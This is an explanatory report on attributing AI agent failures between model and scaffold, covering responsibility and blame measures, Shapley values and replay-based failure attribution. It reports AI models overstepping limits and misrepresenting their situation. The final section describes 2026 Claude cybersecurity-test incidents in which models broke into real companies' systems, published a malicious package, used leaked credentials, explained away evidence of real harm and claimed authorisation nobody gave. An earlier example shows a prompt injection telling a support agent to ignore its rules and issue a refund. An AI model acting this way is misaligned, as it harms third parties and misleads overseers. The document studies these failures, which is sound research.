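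Responsibility scores are not shares of a whole, so they need not add up to 1. Those two halves do, but the scores of the two faults behind the first refund add up to 2, and those of the six voters in the close election add up to 6. A score of 1 for the model means only that changing the model would have been enough to prevent the failure. A reader who sees "responsibility 1" in an incident report may take it for 100% and conclude that the scaffold had no part in the failure, even though the scaffold may also score 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

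The score is useful for judging safeguards, and Chockler and Halpern suggest it as a measure of fault tolerance. Suppose a complaint leads to a wrong refund only when both faults are present, and the shop uses the cautious model and requires approval. Either safeguard alone is enough to prevent the wrong refund, so each scores 1/2 for the good outcome. If the shop drops approval, there is still no wrong refund, but the cautious model's score rises to 1. The higher score shows that the shop has only one safeguard left, before any wrong refund has occurred.

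Like the verdict on what caused a failure, the score depends on how the investigator describes the situation. Suppose a run fails because its text exceeds a limit of 60,000 tokens. The scaffold pasted in 80,000 tokens of documents and the model wrote 30,000 tokens of replies. If the scaffold could only have pasted all the documents or none, the replies score 0, because they never make the difference. If it could also have pasted half, the replies score 1/2, because in that case the text would fit without them (40,000 tokens) but not with them (70,000). The documents score 1 under both descriptions. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the same arithmetic for two voters, one with a block of 8 votes and one with a block of 3. The second voter's score depends on whether voters may split their blocks.

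Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions alternatives. One of them halves the score for every extra change, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election a score of 1/32. Chockler and Halpern also suggest weights. If an investigator gives the fault of ignoring the policy a weight of 3 and the outdated policy a weight of 1, the faults score 3/4 and 1/4. But somebody has to choose the weights, and they make no difference when the failure needed both faults. Each fault then still scores 1, because nothing else has to change.

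*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the formula qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. Halpern cites later experiments suggesting that people also consider how many different changes would have made a cause decisive.

### What the builder knew

Degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected an action to have, given their beliefs beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

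On the simplest reading of the failure rates, removing the approval step from the refund agent makes the difference in 38 of every 100 runs with the eager model and in 2 of every 100 with the cautious one. The removal has responsibility 1 in those runs and 0 in the others. A builder who removed the step knowing the model was eager therefore has a degree of blame of 0.38 for a wrong refund. The degree of blame is 0.02 for a builder who was sure the model was cautious, and about 0.06 for one who thought there was a 10% chance that it was eager.

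The same calculation applies to the model's developer, who may know the model well but not the scaffolds that customers build around it. Releasing the eager model instead of the cautious one changes the outcome in 1 run in 100 if the shop requires approval and in 37 runs in 100 if it does not.

These figures depend on what people believed, but a court may care more about what they should have believed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given those beliefs, but high if the doctor should have read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. If the developer had published test results showing that the model was eager, a lawyer could argue that the builder's figure should be 0.38 rather than 0.02.

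The number changes again once a wrong refund has gone out. The builder who gave a 10% chance to an eager model expected about 7 wrong refunds in 100 runs, and expected the missing step to make the difference in nearly 6 of them. After a wrong refund, that builder should therefore think it about 84% likely that the missing step made the difference. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories differ over whether to use the beliefs a person had, should have had, or has afterwards.

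*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018) sets a stricter condition, under which people are to blame for an outcome only if they knew they could prevent it and knew how. A developer who is confident that some change in training would fix a model's eagerness, but doesn't know which change, would not be to blame for failing to make it.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame leaves out intentions and the merits of the alternatives, so it is only one part of a moral judgment. It applies to the people and companies that choose models and scaffolds, since a scaffold has no beliefs about what it will cause.

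### The Shapley value

A company that wants shares adding up to 100% needs another method. The usual choice comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. The players join the group one at a time, and each player's share is the average, over every possible order, of the amount by which the total rises when that player joins:

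*φᵢ* = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(players before *i*, and *i*) − *v*(players before *i*)]

Here *n* is the number of players, *v* is the amount a group earns, and the sum covers all *n*! orders.

For an agent, the players are its parts. The value of a set of parts is how much the failure rate rises when those parts are switched to their failing versions and the rest stay as they are in the reference configuration. If the reference is the cautious model with approval, switching to the eager model adds 1 point when it comes first and 37 when it comes second, an average of 19. Removing approval adds 2 points when it comes first and 38 when it comes second, an average of 20. The two shares add up to the full rise of 39 points.

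*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) recommends the Shapley value because the result does not depend on the order in which someone replaces the parts. It lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two parts that contribute the same amount to every set of other parts get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a part that never makes a difference gets nothing.
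- **Additivity:** if the total is the sum of two quantities, each part's share is the sum of its shares of the two. A shop could therefore divide wrong refunds and late replies separately and add the results.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies these axioms, but they apply only after someone has chosen the parts, the reference configuration and the quantity to divide.

Even after those choices are made, the shares don't show how the parts combine. The table compares the refund agent with the second shop, where either fault alone is enough for a wrong refund, and with an invented third shop, where the effects of the two faults add. The third shop's rates are 1% with neither fault, 20% with the eager model alone, 21% with missing approval alone and 40% with both.

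| | Model's share | Scaffold's share | Fall if only the model changes | Fall if only the scaffold changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 19 | 20 | 37 | 38 |
| Third shop, effects add | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Second shop, either fault enough | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The shares are almost the same in all three shops, but replacing the model removes nearly all the wrong refunds in the first, hardly any in the second and about half in the third. With two parts, each part's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half of the interaction contrast, so the interaction cannot be recovered from the shares. Degree of responsibility does distinguish the first shop from the second, because it gives each fault a score of 1 when the failure needed both and 1/2 when either was enough.

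### Counting the parts

Suppose a failure would not have happened if the model or any part of the scaffold had been different. The model's Shapley share then depends on how the investigator divides the scaffold, even though the agent and its failures stay the same. The share is 1/2 if the scaffold counts as one part, 1/3 if it counts as two parts (permissions and prompt), and 1/6 if it counts as five.

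*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in markets for training data, where sellers can exploit it to cheat. Two sellers own data that is worth something only in combination, so each earns half. If one of them registers under two names and divides the data between them, there seem to be three sellers, and the one who cheated collects 2/3. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every registered name its exact Shapley value and also ensure that nobody gains by splitting into several names.

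This can affect an argument about agents even when both sides list the parts accurately. A model's developer has a reason to list the scaffold's permissions, prompt, tools and memory separately, while the scaffold's builder has a reason to count the scaffold as one part and list the model's pretraining, later training and sampling settings separately.

Splitting a part can also lower its combined share. The next table keeps the refund agent's four failure rates and changes only how the missing approval step is described. In the second row, approval disappears only if a permission and a prompt are both wrong. In the third row, either of two routes is enough to bypass approval.

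| The missing approval step | Model's share | Scaffold's combined share |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 19 | 20 |
| Two settings, both wrong | 13 | 26 |
| Two routes, either enough | 25 | 14 |

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, found a similar effect in Shapley-value explanations of a model's predictions. Adding an exact duplicate of one input can change the shares of all the inputs, although the predictions stay the same. They point out that two discrimination audits of the same system could therefore reach different figures, depending on whether the auditors count a harmless input that perfectly tracks a sensitive one.

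A related measure, the Banzhaf index, averages a part's contribution over all sets of other parts, giving each set equal weight. It doesn't solve the problem, since Burnat and Davidson show that splitting a needed part in two leaves the combined score of the pieces equal to the original score, but splitting it into three or more lowers the total. In the failure that needs the model and five scaffold parts, each of the six gets 1/32, leaving more than four fifths of the failure unassigned.

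### The reference configuration and mismatched parts

The shares also depend on what the investigator compares the failing agent with. Suppose the shop's only alternative to the eager model is a slightly less eager one, which sends wrong refunds in 2% of runs with approval and 35% without. If the baseline is that model with approval, the eager model's share of the 38-point rise is 2.5 points and the missing approval step's is 35.5. The model's share has fallen from about half to about 7%, although the shop's agent has not changed.

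A less obvious choice is how to treat parts that normally go together. When the investigator swaps in the cautious model, they can keep the prompt written for the eager model or use the one that builders usually give the cautious model. Keeping the old prompt tests a combination that nobody would use, but changing it gives the model credit or blame for the prompt's effects. Kumar and colleagues describe the corresponding choice for a model's inputs as a catch-22. Replacing some inputs independently of the others produces cases unlike any in the data, while preserving the usual connections between inputs can give a share to an input that has no effect on the output.

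The shop would also need many test runs to calculate the shares. The model and five scaffold parts give 2⁶ = 64 configurations. Reliably distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes 2,300 runs, so if every configuration needed that many, the total would be about 147,000.

### Properties of blame that conflict

A better rule than Shapley's might avoid these difficulties. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compare several rules for dividing blame among agents that work together. They measure the group's loss as the gap between its actual performance and the best it could have achieved, and examine how much of that loss to blame on each agent. Besides efficiency, symmetry and zero blame for an agent that never makes a difference, they want performance monotonicity, which means that if one agent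 changes its behaviour while the others stay the same, and the group does at least as well as before, that agent should not get more blame.

They prove that no rule can have all four properties, using two agents that each choose between three actions. At first the group loses 2 points, and either agent could have prevented the whole loss alone, so by efficiency and symmetry each gets 1 point of blame. Then the first agent switches to an action that cuts the loss to 1.1 points. Nothing the second agent does can now reduce the loss further, so it gets no blame and the first agent gets all 1.1 points, which means the first agent's blame rose because it improved. By analogy, a developer who makes a model partly safer, in a way that no scaffold can improve on, could end up with more of the blame than before.

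The Shapley value does not satisfy performance monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated one agent steering through a grid while another could override it for a small penalty, much as a reviewer can block an agent's actions. They varied how accurate the reviewer's beliefs about the first agent were. Under the Shapley value, the reviewer received less blame with some inaccurate beliefs than with correct ones, so a reviewer that wanted to avoid blame would have had a reason to act on inaccurate beliefs.

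Blaming each agent for the loss it could have prevented by changing alone does reward improvement. This rule applies the swap test to blame, but the shares it assigns need not add up to the total loss. They add up to far more than the whole loss for the refund agent, and to almost none of it in the second shop.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. It considers every set of agents, divides the amount that set could have saved equally among the members that affect it, and averages each agent's shares over the sets. For the refund agent, this gives about 18.8 points to the model and 19.2 to the scaffold. In the second shop, it gives each part 7 points, leaving 26 of the 40 unassigned. The rule satisfies weaker forms of efficiency and performance monotonicity.

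Another reasonable requirement is that no group of agents should be blamed for more of the loss than it could have prevented by changing. For the refund agent, this allows any division of the 39 points that gives the model between 1 and 37. The second shop has the opposite problem, because the requirement limits each part to 1 point and again leaves most of the loss unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single rule is best.

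All these rules assign blame based only on results. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a driver who ran a stop sign but could then do nothing to avoid a crash, and another who broke no traffic law but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. These rules would blame the second driver more. In the same way, they could blame a model that obeyed every instruction if a disobedient model would, by chance, have prevented the harm.

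### Blaming a group before dividing the blame

In the second shop, the developer and the builder could each say that acting alone would have achieved almost nothing. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a larger case of this kind. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects many of the others to overfish, so each can say that stopping alone would have changed nothing.

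They judge the group first. Its blame depends on how far the members could have lowered the chance of the bad outcome by coordinating, and on how much effort or expense that would have taken. A group of fishermen has little blame if they have no common language, and a lot if they could easily have agreed on a limit. In the second shop, the developer and the builder are together to blame for nearly all of the 40 points if one phone call between them would have led to both repairs.

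Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame by the Shapley value, which gives the developer and the builder about 20 points each. They rely on Young's (1985) proof that only this rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that someone who contributes more to the blame of every group should get more blame individually. A person's share also depends on what acting differently would have cost. In their example of a seven-member committee that votes down a useful bill, one member's blame is about 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units and about 0.120 if it would have cost 500.

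Some philosophers reject this last step. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss Cooper (1968), who compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the carrots. Cooper thought a group could similarly be to blame without each member having a definite share. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that he would reject efficiency, the axiom that requires the shares to add up.

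### When a fixed division is useful

Cooper's objection is a reason to doubt that a Shapley share measures some hidden quantity of responsibility. But people often need a division for practical reasons, as when two departments split a heating bill, and they can use one without believing that it measures responsibility. The Shapley value has advantages for this purpose because the shares always add up to the total and do not depend on the order in which people test the parts.

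The Shapley value works only after people have agreed on the parts. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) shows that once someone has sorted the parts into groups, exactly one division among the groups satisfies versions of the usual axioms. Burnat and Davidson's remedy for false names similarly groups copied and nearly copied data before calculating any payments. In their tests, sellers who submitted copies under extra names earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times after grouping. But comparing the data can't identify a seller who splits a dataset into pieces with nothing in common, and grouping those pieces requires evidence about who owns them. Similarly, a company can group a scaffold's prompt and permissions because one team maintains both.

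Shares can also help an engineer decide what to inspect. The second shop's two faults get 20 points each, so both go on the inspection list, although tests of single repairs would miss them. Shah uses the same averaging to rank the steps of a run. A part's place on the list is a reason to test it in combination with others, but its share does not predict the gain from repairing it alone.

Suppose one team chooses the shop's model, another maintains its scaffold, and in January they agree to split the cost of wrong refunds between their budgets by Shapley value. They count the model and the scaffold as the two parts and use the cautious model with approval as the reference. If wrong refunds beyond the reference rate cost $39,000 that year, the model team pays $19,000 and the scaffold team $20,000. If they had waited until December to choose the parts, each team could have worked out which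 list of parts would cost it least.

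## Replaying a recorded run to find the deciding step

An engineer repairing an agent usually starts with the log of a failed run and looks for the step where it went wrong, a task researchers call failure attribution. Many failed runs have no single deciding step, so this is harder than a step-by-step log makes it look. Even when there is one, finding it does not settle whether the model or the scaffold was at fault.

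### Reading the log

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents, and experts marked the step that caused each failure. Under its definition, a step is a decisive error if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the root cause is the earliest one. This applies the but-for test to one step of a run instead of one component of the agent.

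Most people and models apply this definition by reading the log and judging what a correction would have done. Shah notes that the best method in 2025 chose the experts' step only about 14% of the time. Scores have since risen. *AgenTracer* (2026) trained a small model on failures labelled by replay and fault injection, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned each log into a graph of the dependencies between steps. Their method named the right step in 29.3% of runs by hand-designed systems and 52.0% of runs by automatically generated ones.

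*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 8.27% over earlier methods. It also changes the definition of the decisive error. If no single correction would rescue the run, the decisive error is the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This definition still doesn't identify a decisive error when the failure is overdetermined.

The builders of a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), replay a successful run exactly up to some step, inject one error there and let the run continue. This gave them 12,326 failed runs in which they know where the error is without relying on experts' judgment. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that on 311 of these runs, by an agent that plays text games, GPT-4.1 found the error 58.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 57.2% and o3 56.3%.

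But Xu and Gao found that a simple word-based classifier, which scored each step without seeing any other, located the error in all 311 runs, so the injected errors were recognisable from their wording alone. In this agent's runs, the model's written reasoning also stopped after the injected error. Small models trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge checked the faulty step against the rest of the run.

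Labels from real failures have a similar weakness. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step matched the labels they tested 67% to 96% of the time.

Experts also disagree with one another. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 289 logs to three experienced engineers. Of the steps that at least one engineer blamed, 16.2% were blamed by all three and 56.1% by only one. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search blames an early step, while another who accepts starting with code blames a later one. They have different reference runs in mind, much as two engineers can have different reference configurations.

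People agree much better on a coarser question. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), human annotators looked at failures on a software benchmark and judged whether the agent had made a mistake or the task was defective. Their agreement score was 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Restarting the run

Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, changes a step and runs the agent from there. In Shah's example, a support agent receives a customer's message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation.

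For each step *k*, the program records the exact context *s*ₖ, the action *a*ₖ that the model drew, and the result *o*ₖ that came back from the tool. At the end, a rule chosen by the user scores the outcome *y* between 0 and 1. Shah treats this record as a causal model, much like Halpern's equations but with each action left as a random draw. The program can intervene in five ways:

- **Redraw the action:** ask the same model for another reply to the same context.
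- **Force an action:** put a chosen action in place of the recorded one.
- **Change an observation:** replace the result that a tool returned.
- **Edit the context:** alter the history that the model reads at that step.
- **Swap the model:** use a different model from that step onward.

After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions again. The program restarts the run many times, compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded outcome, and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.

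Shah looks for the deciding step by redrawing, but this method can mislead. Suppose the support agent sent a wrong refund, and 100 redraws at each step gave these invented results.

| Step redrawn | Wrong refunds in 100 restarts |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40 |
| Decide to refund | 40 |
| Call the refund tool | 100 |
| Write the confirmation | 100 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because redrawing the lookup also redraws the decision that follows it. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, and calls it the point of commitment. Here, that step is the decision to refund. The outcome is already settled when the agent calls the refund tool, where a reader of the log might place the error.

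Shah's rule and the Who&When definition can select different steps in the same run. If an early check and a late second look would each have prevented the failure, the Who&When definition selects the early step and Shah's rule selects the late one.

### A failure that needs two steps

To test the program, Shah built artificial runs with known causes. In one, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and a third step has no effect. As with the refund agent's two faults, the effect of changing one of the two steps depends on the other. If a redrawn step almost never went wrong, the two effects would add up to about 2 when each is measured with the other step held at its faulty value, and to about 0 when the other step is redrawn too.

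In Shah's test, a redrawn step goes wrong again with probability *q* = 0.3. The outcome is certainly bad when both steps keep their recorded values, bad 30% of the time when one is redrawn, and bad 9% of the time when both are, so the total effect to divide is 1 − *q*² = 0.91. Each step therefore has an effect of 0.70 while the other keeps its faulty value and 0.21 while the other is redrawn. The Shapley value averages the two, which gives 0.455 for each step. Shah's program, which estimates the shares from random samples, gave 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the irrelevant step.

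The point-of-commitment rule would wrongly name only the later of the two steps in this run, because redrawing that step still prevents most of the bad outcomes. The failure depended just as much on the earlier step.

These were artificial runs, and Shah's demonstrations use mock tools. A replay of a real refund could send real money.

### Replays of real coding runs

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent partway through its failed runs. They ran the model Qwen3.6-27B in the scaffold mini-SWE-agent eight times on each of 150 programming tasks, then chose failed runs on tasks that the agent sometimes solved. They rebuilt each run's files by rerunning its recorded commands and checking every result against the log. From each of many points in the run, they let the agent continue at least eight times and counted the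 successes.

Replaying a failed run gives a curve of the agent's chance of success over the steps. The curve starts at the task's ordinary pass rate and ends at zero, so the drops minus any recoveries equal that pass rate. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from before a file search at step 6 and in none of 32 from after it. The search had turned the agent's attention to the wrong part of the program.

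Most failures had no single deciding step. In 17 of the 47 failed runs, one fall made up at least half of the total loss in the agent's chance of success. In the other 30, the chance fell gradually over several steps. When Shen and colleagues simulated their measurement on curves whose largest fall was known, it found the exact step in only 28% of trials, because several small falls looked alike. They could more reliably locate a point of no return, the step from which they were confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%.

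They also asked four OpenAI models to read the logs and name the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest fall in the agent's chance of success. At 66% of the steps the models named, that chance did not fall at all. The largest fall came at or before the agent's first edit in 35 of 47 runs, and it came most often when the agent was only reading files. The models blamed edits far more often, probably because a wrong idea is easier to see once it is in the code.

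Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting the agent at a point chosen from the curve would raise its expected success on these tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting where a judge located the mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs, and restarting would discard those runs.

Some failures have no deciding step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and looked for the earliest action after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 failures, or 11.1%, contained such an action. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the job. For those 66, naming the last step as the deciding one did little better than chance.

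Other runs have several steps that could count as the deciding step. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) asked 13 models to propose one replacement action for each of 62 failed office tasks. They then restored the run to that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue from there five times. To allow for luck, they subtracted the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent repeated its original action at the same step, from the success rate with the replacement.

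One of these runs failed a check on the agent's email to a customer. Seven models proposed a better email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded three times out of five, compared with none for the placebo. A benchmark with one correct label would have counted one of these repairs as wrong, even though either could rescue the run. Across all the tasks, GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about the deciding step, but ranked eighth at repairing failures.

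### Why the step does not name the component

Suppose a replay finds one deciding step, such as the support agent's decision to refund. The model made that decision, but the scaffold had assembled its context, which included the hidden instruction. The engineer can delete the instruction from the context and restart, or keep it and swap in a model that ignores such instructions. If each change alone stops most of the wrong refunds, the context and the model were both but-for causes at that step. The engineer then knows where the interaction happened but still has to decide whether to repair the model or the scaffold.

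Redrawing steps can't show whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure, because it keeps both the same. It shows when the run could still have gone better by luck. A failure can therefore have a clear cause but no deciding step. With the parser that cuts file names at the first space, every redraw fails too, so the point-of-commitment rule finds no such step. Shen and colleagues set such tasks aside for the same reason, and 28 of their 150 tasks failed in all eight runs.

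The other interventions can test components, but they don't correspond exactly to the scaffold's parts. For example, none of the five changes a permission directly. An engineer could simulate a missing approval step by replacing the refund tool's result with a message that a staff member refused the refund, as long as the replay also prevents the payment.

*Who&When Pro* injects an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, according to Xu and Gao. Each label correctly marks the step where the model went wrong, but the model did so because the added instruction had changed its context. The label doesn't show whether another model would have resisted the instruction.

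A scaffold can also affect a step without changing the words. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment that moved wrong claims, unaltered, from a model's own reasoning into messages from a user, a tool or a memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. In an agent, the scaffold determines whether text appears as the model's own reasoning or as a message from one of these other sources.

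The location of the deciding step can itself depend on a scaffold setting. Shen and colleagues' agent had a limit of 100 steps, and a restarted run normally got only the remaining steps. When they gave ten of the runs a full 100 steps after each restart, the deciding step moved by more than three steps in four of them. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, it moved to a later step in all ten. The step limit therefore caused part of what had looked like the model losing its way.

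### Cause and co-occurrence

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that labeling a failure from its finished transcript can't separate what caused it from what merely accompanied it. They cite an earlier study that sorted agent failures into 14 types and found that one type, verification failures, was also common in successful runs.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into a similar problem with a safety benchmark in which attackers plant malicious content for the agent to find. Among the attacks that succeeded, 84.9% had reached the agent through an online service's reply. This doesn't show that such services are especially dangerous, because the benchmark's designers had put the malicious content there in 84.6% of the tasks. After allowing for the type of attack and the harmful behaviour it aimed at, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated an odds ratio of 1.15 for services compared with local files, with an interval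 from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore compatible with services being more dangerous than local files, less dangerous or no different.

Rerunning the agent avoids this problem only if the restored run starts from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this by saving snapshots at 24 points in simulated tasks and continuing from each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. The script used tools that failed at random in either 5% or 20% of calls. The restored states had the same hashes (fingerprints computed from the saved data) as the originals, but the continuation differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases at the lower failure rate and in 20 of 24 at the higher one.

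The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls failed. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have suggested that the replay was faithful. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position, every restored run matched the live one.

The final grade was the same in every case because the script retried its calls until they worked, so an engineer who compared only the grades would have missed the problem. Nobody has measured how much such differences change the behaviour of an agent controlled by a language model.

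### A standard of evidence and its cost

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who says an agent failed because of something in its history should support the claim by running the agent. The investigator restores a state from the middle of the run, changes only the part of the history that the explanation names, and lets the same agent continue from both versions. They describe four useful changes: correcting an earlier error, crediting the same text to a different source, replacing the history with harmless text of the same length, and inserting an error where there was none.

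Editing only an agent's history does not undo its actions. If an agent deleted a file and later failed, removing the deletion from its history does not bring the file back. The replay then measures only the effect of the agent reading about the deletion, while the file is still missing. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the investigator has to restart the run from before it happened.

The standard also calls for a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs, with the required rate fixed in advance. A claim about one particular run requires exact agreement. A claim about failure rates only requires restored runs to behave like unrestored ones on average. Exact agreement may not be achievable for models that a company serves over the internet. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such service with the same random seed, the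 replies differed in all four comparisons. A serving system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its replies.

Few papers meet this standard. Two AI coders worked from notes on 41 papers about agent failures. One found a single paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

Finding the deciding step by replay can take many continuations. Shen and colleagues needed about 331 for each failed run, and could faithfully rebuild only 70 of the 94 runs they tried. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have sketched, but not run, an experiment on how errors in an agent's history affect its later work. Its main part would need 6,912 continuations, from eight versions of the history, 288 starting states and three repetitions. They calculate that it could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points or more.

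The proposal lets investigators estimate the result without rerunning every case, provided they have checked the estimation method against cases they did rerun. A narrower question also requires fewer reruns. Canale and Soulis test a proposed repair with ten continuations, five with the new action and five with the placebo, although their simulated office is deterministic and easy to restore. An engineer can learn from ten continuations whether a better email would probably have saved the run, but not whether the email was the only thing wrong.

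## The 2026 Claude cybersecurity-test incidents and their changing diagnosis

Anthropic diagnosed the same failures twice in 2026. In July it mainly blamed a faulty test set-up. In September it concluded that its models had misbehaved, after restarting the recorded runs with altered evidence or instructions, or with a different model. Some of the facts and the question Anthropic was asking about them changed between the two reports.

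### Break-ins during safety tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

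In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its intended target, found a real company with nearly the same name, and took data from its systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within an hour, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target when the exercise shut that machine down, then searched more widely and broke into an unrelated company's system.

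A wider search in August turned up a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into a third party's machine. All the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, which is normal in tests of what a model can do.

### The July diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it added that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. Its main reason was that the models misunderstood their situation. Their task was to attack, their prompt ruled out internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details. A model could therefore "arguably reasonably" assume that a real server was part of the exercise.

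Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the most recent of the three, stopped once it recognised that its target was a real company. This was consistent with more advanced models responding better, although Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

In this report's terms, this diagnosis points to both the scaffold and the environment. The prompt was false only because the network was open. Anthropic also suspected that the prompt's denial of internet access made the open network more dangerous, writing that the models might have acted differently if the prompt had disclosed their internet access.

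Anthropic criticised Mythos 5 even then. Early in its run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the system clocks showed 2026. Anthropic thought the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed, but treated this as a weakness to work on and the failure as mostly operational.

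### What the models said they believed

Anthropic revised this view on 9 September, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It now attributed two faults to the models. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

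The evidence of bias was strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run individually to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies answered "real" for 79% of the results. During the run itself, the model clearly recognised a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its steps, described the results as simulated in 72%, and didn't address the question in 27%. The comparison is not quite even, because the copies were asked directly and the model during the run was not, but that can't explain why the model was nearly always wrong when it did take a view.

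Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By step 250 that rate had fallen to about 15%. It dropped almost to zero after the scaffold first replaced the history with a summary, and jumped to about 40% after the second summary. So summarizing the history, an ordinary scaffold function, could change the model's stated view of whether its actions might affect real systems.

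When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases the model withdrew the concession and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

None of this proves that the model knew the truth and hid it. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave some hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive on their own. Even without such proof, the July argument is weaker, because it attributed the models' false belief to the set-up. If Mythos 5 maintained that belief by explaining away evidence it could read correctly in isolation, the set-up accounts for only part of the belief.

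Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When asked during its attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also claimed to be authorised in 75% of its answers, reasoning that it could reach the company from the exercise network and that the names matched. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always admitted that nobody had.

### Replays that changed the evidence

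If the false belief caused the behaviour, correcting it should have stopped the behaviour. Anthropic tested this by editing the recorded context, restarting the model from there, and using another Claude model to simulate the tool results. These replays are less faithful than restoring the original machines. They also start in the middle of a run, so the model may just continue what it was already doing in the transcript.

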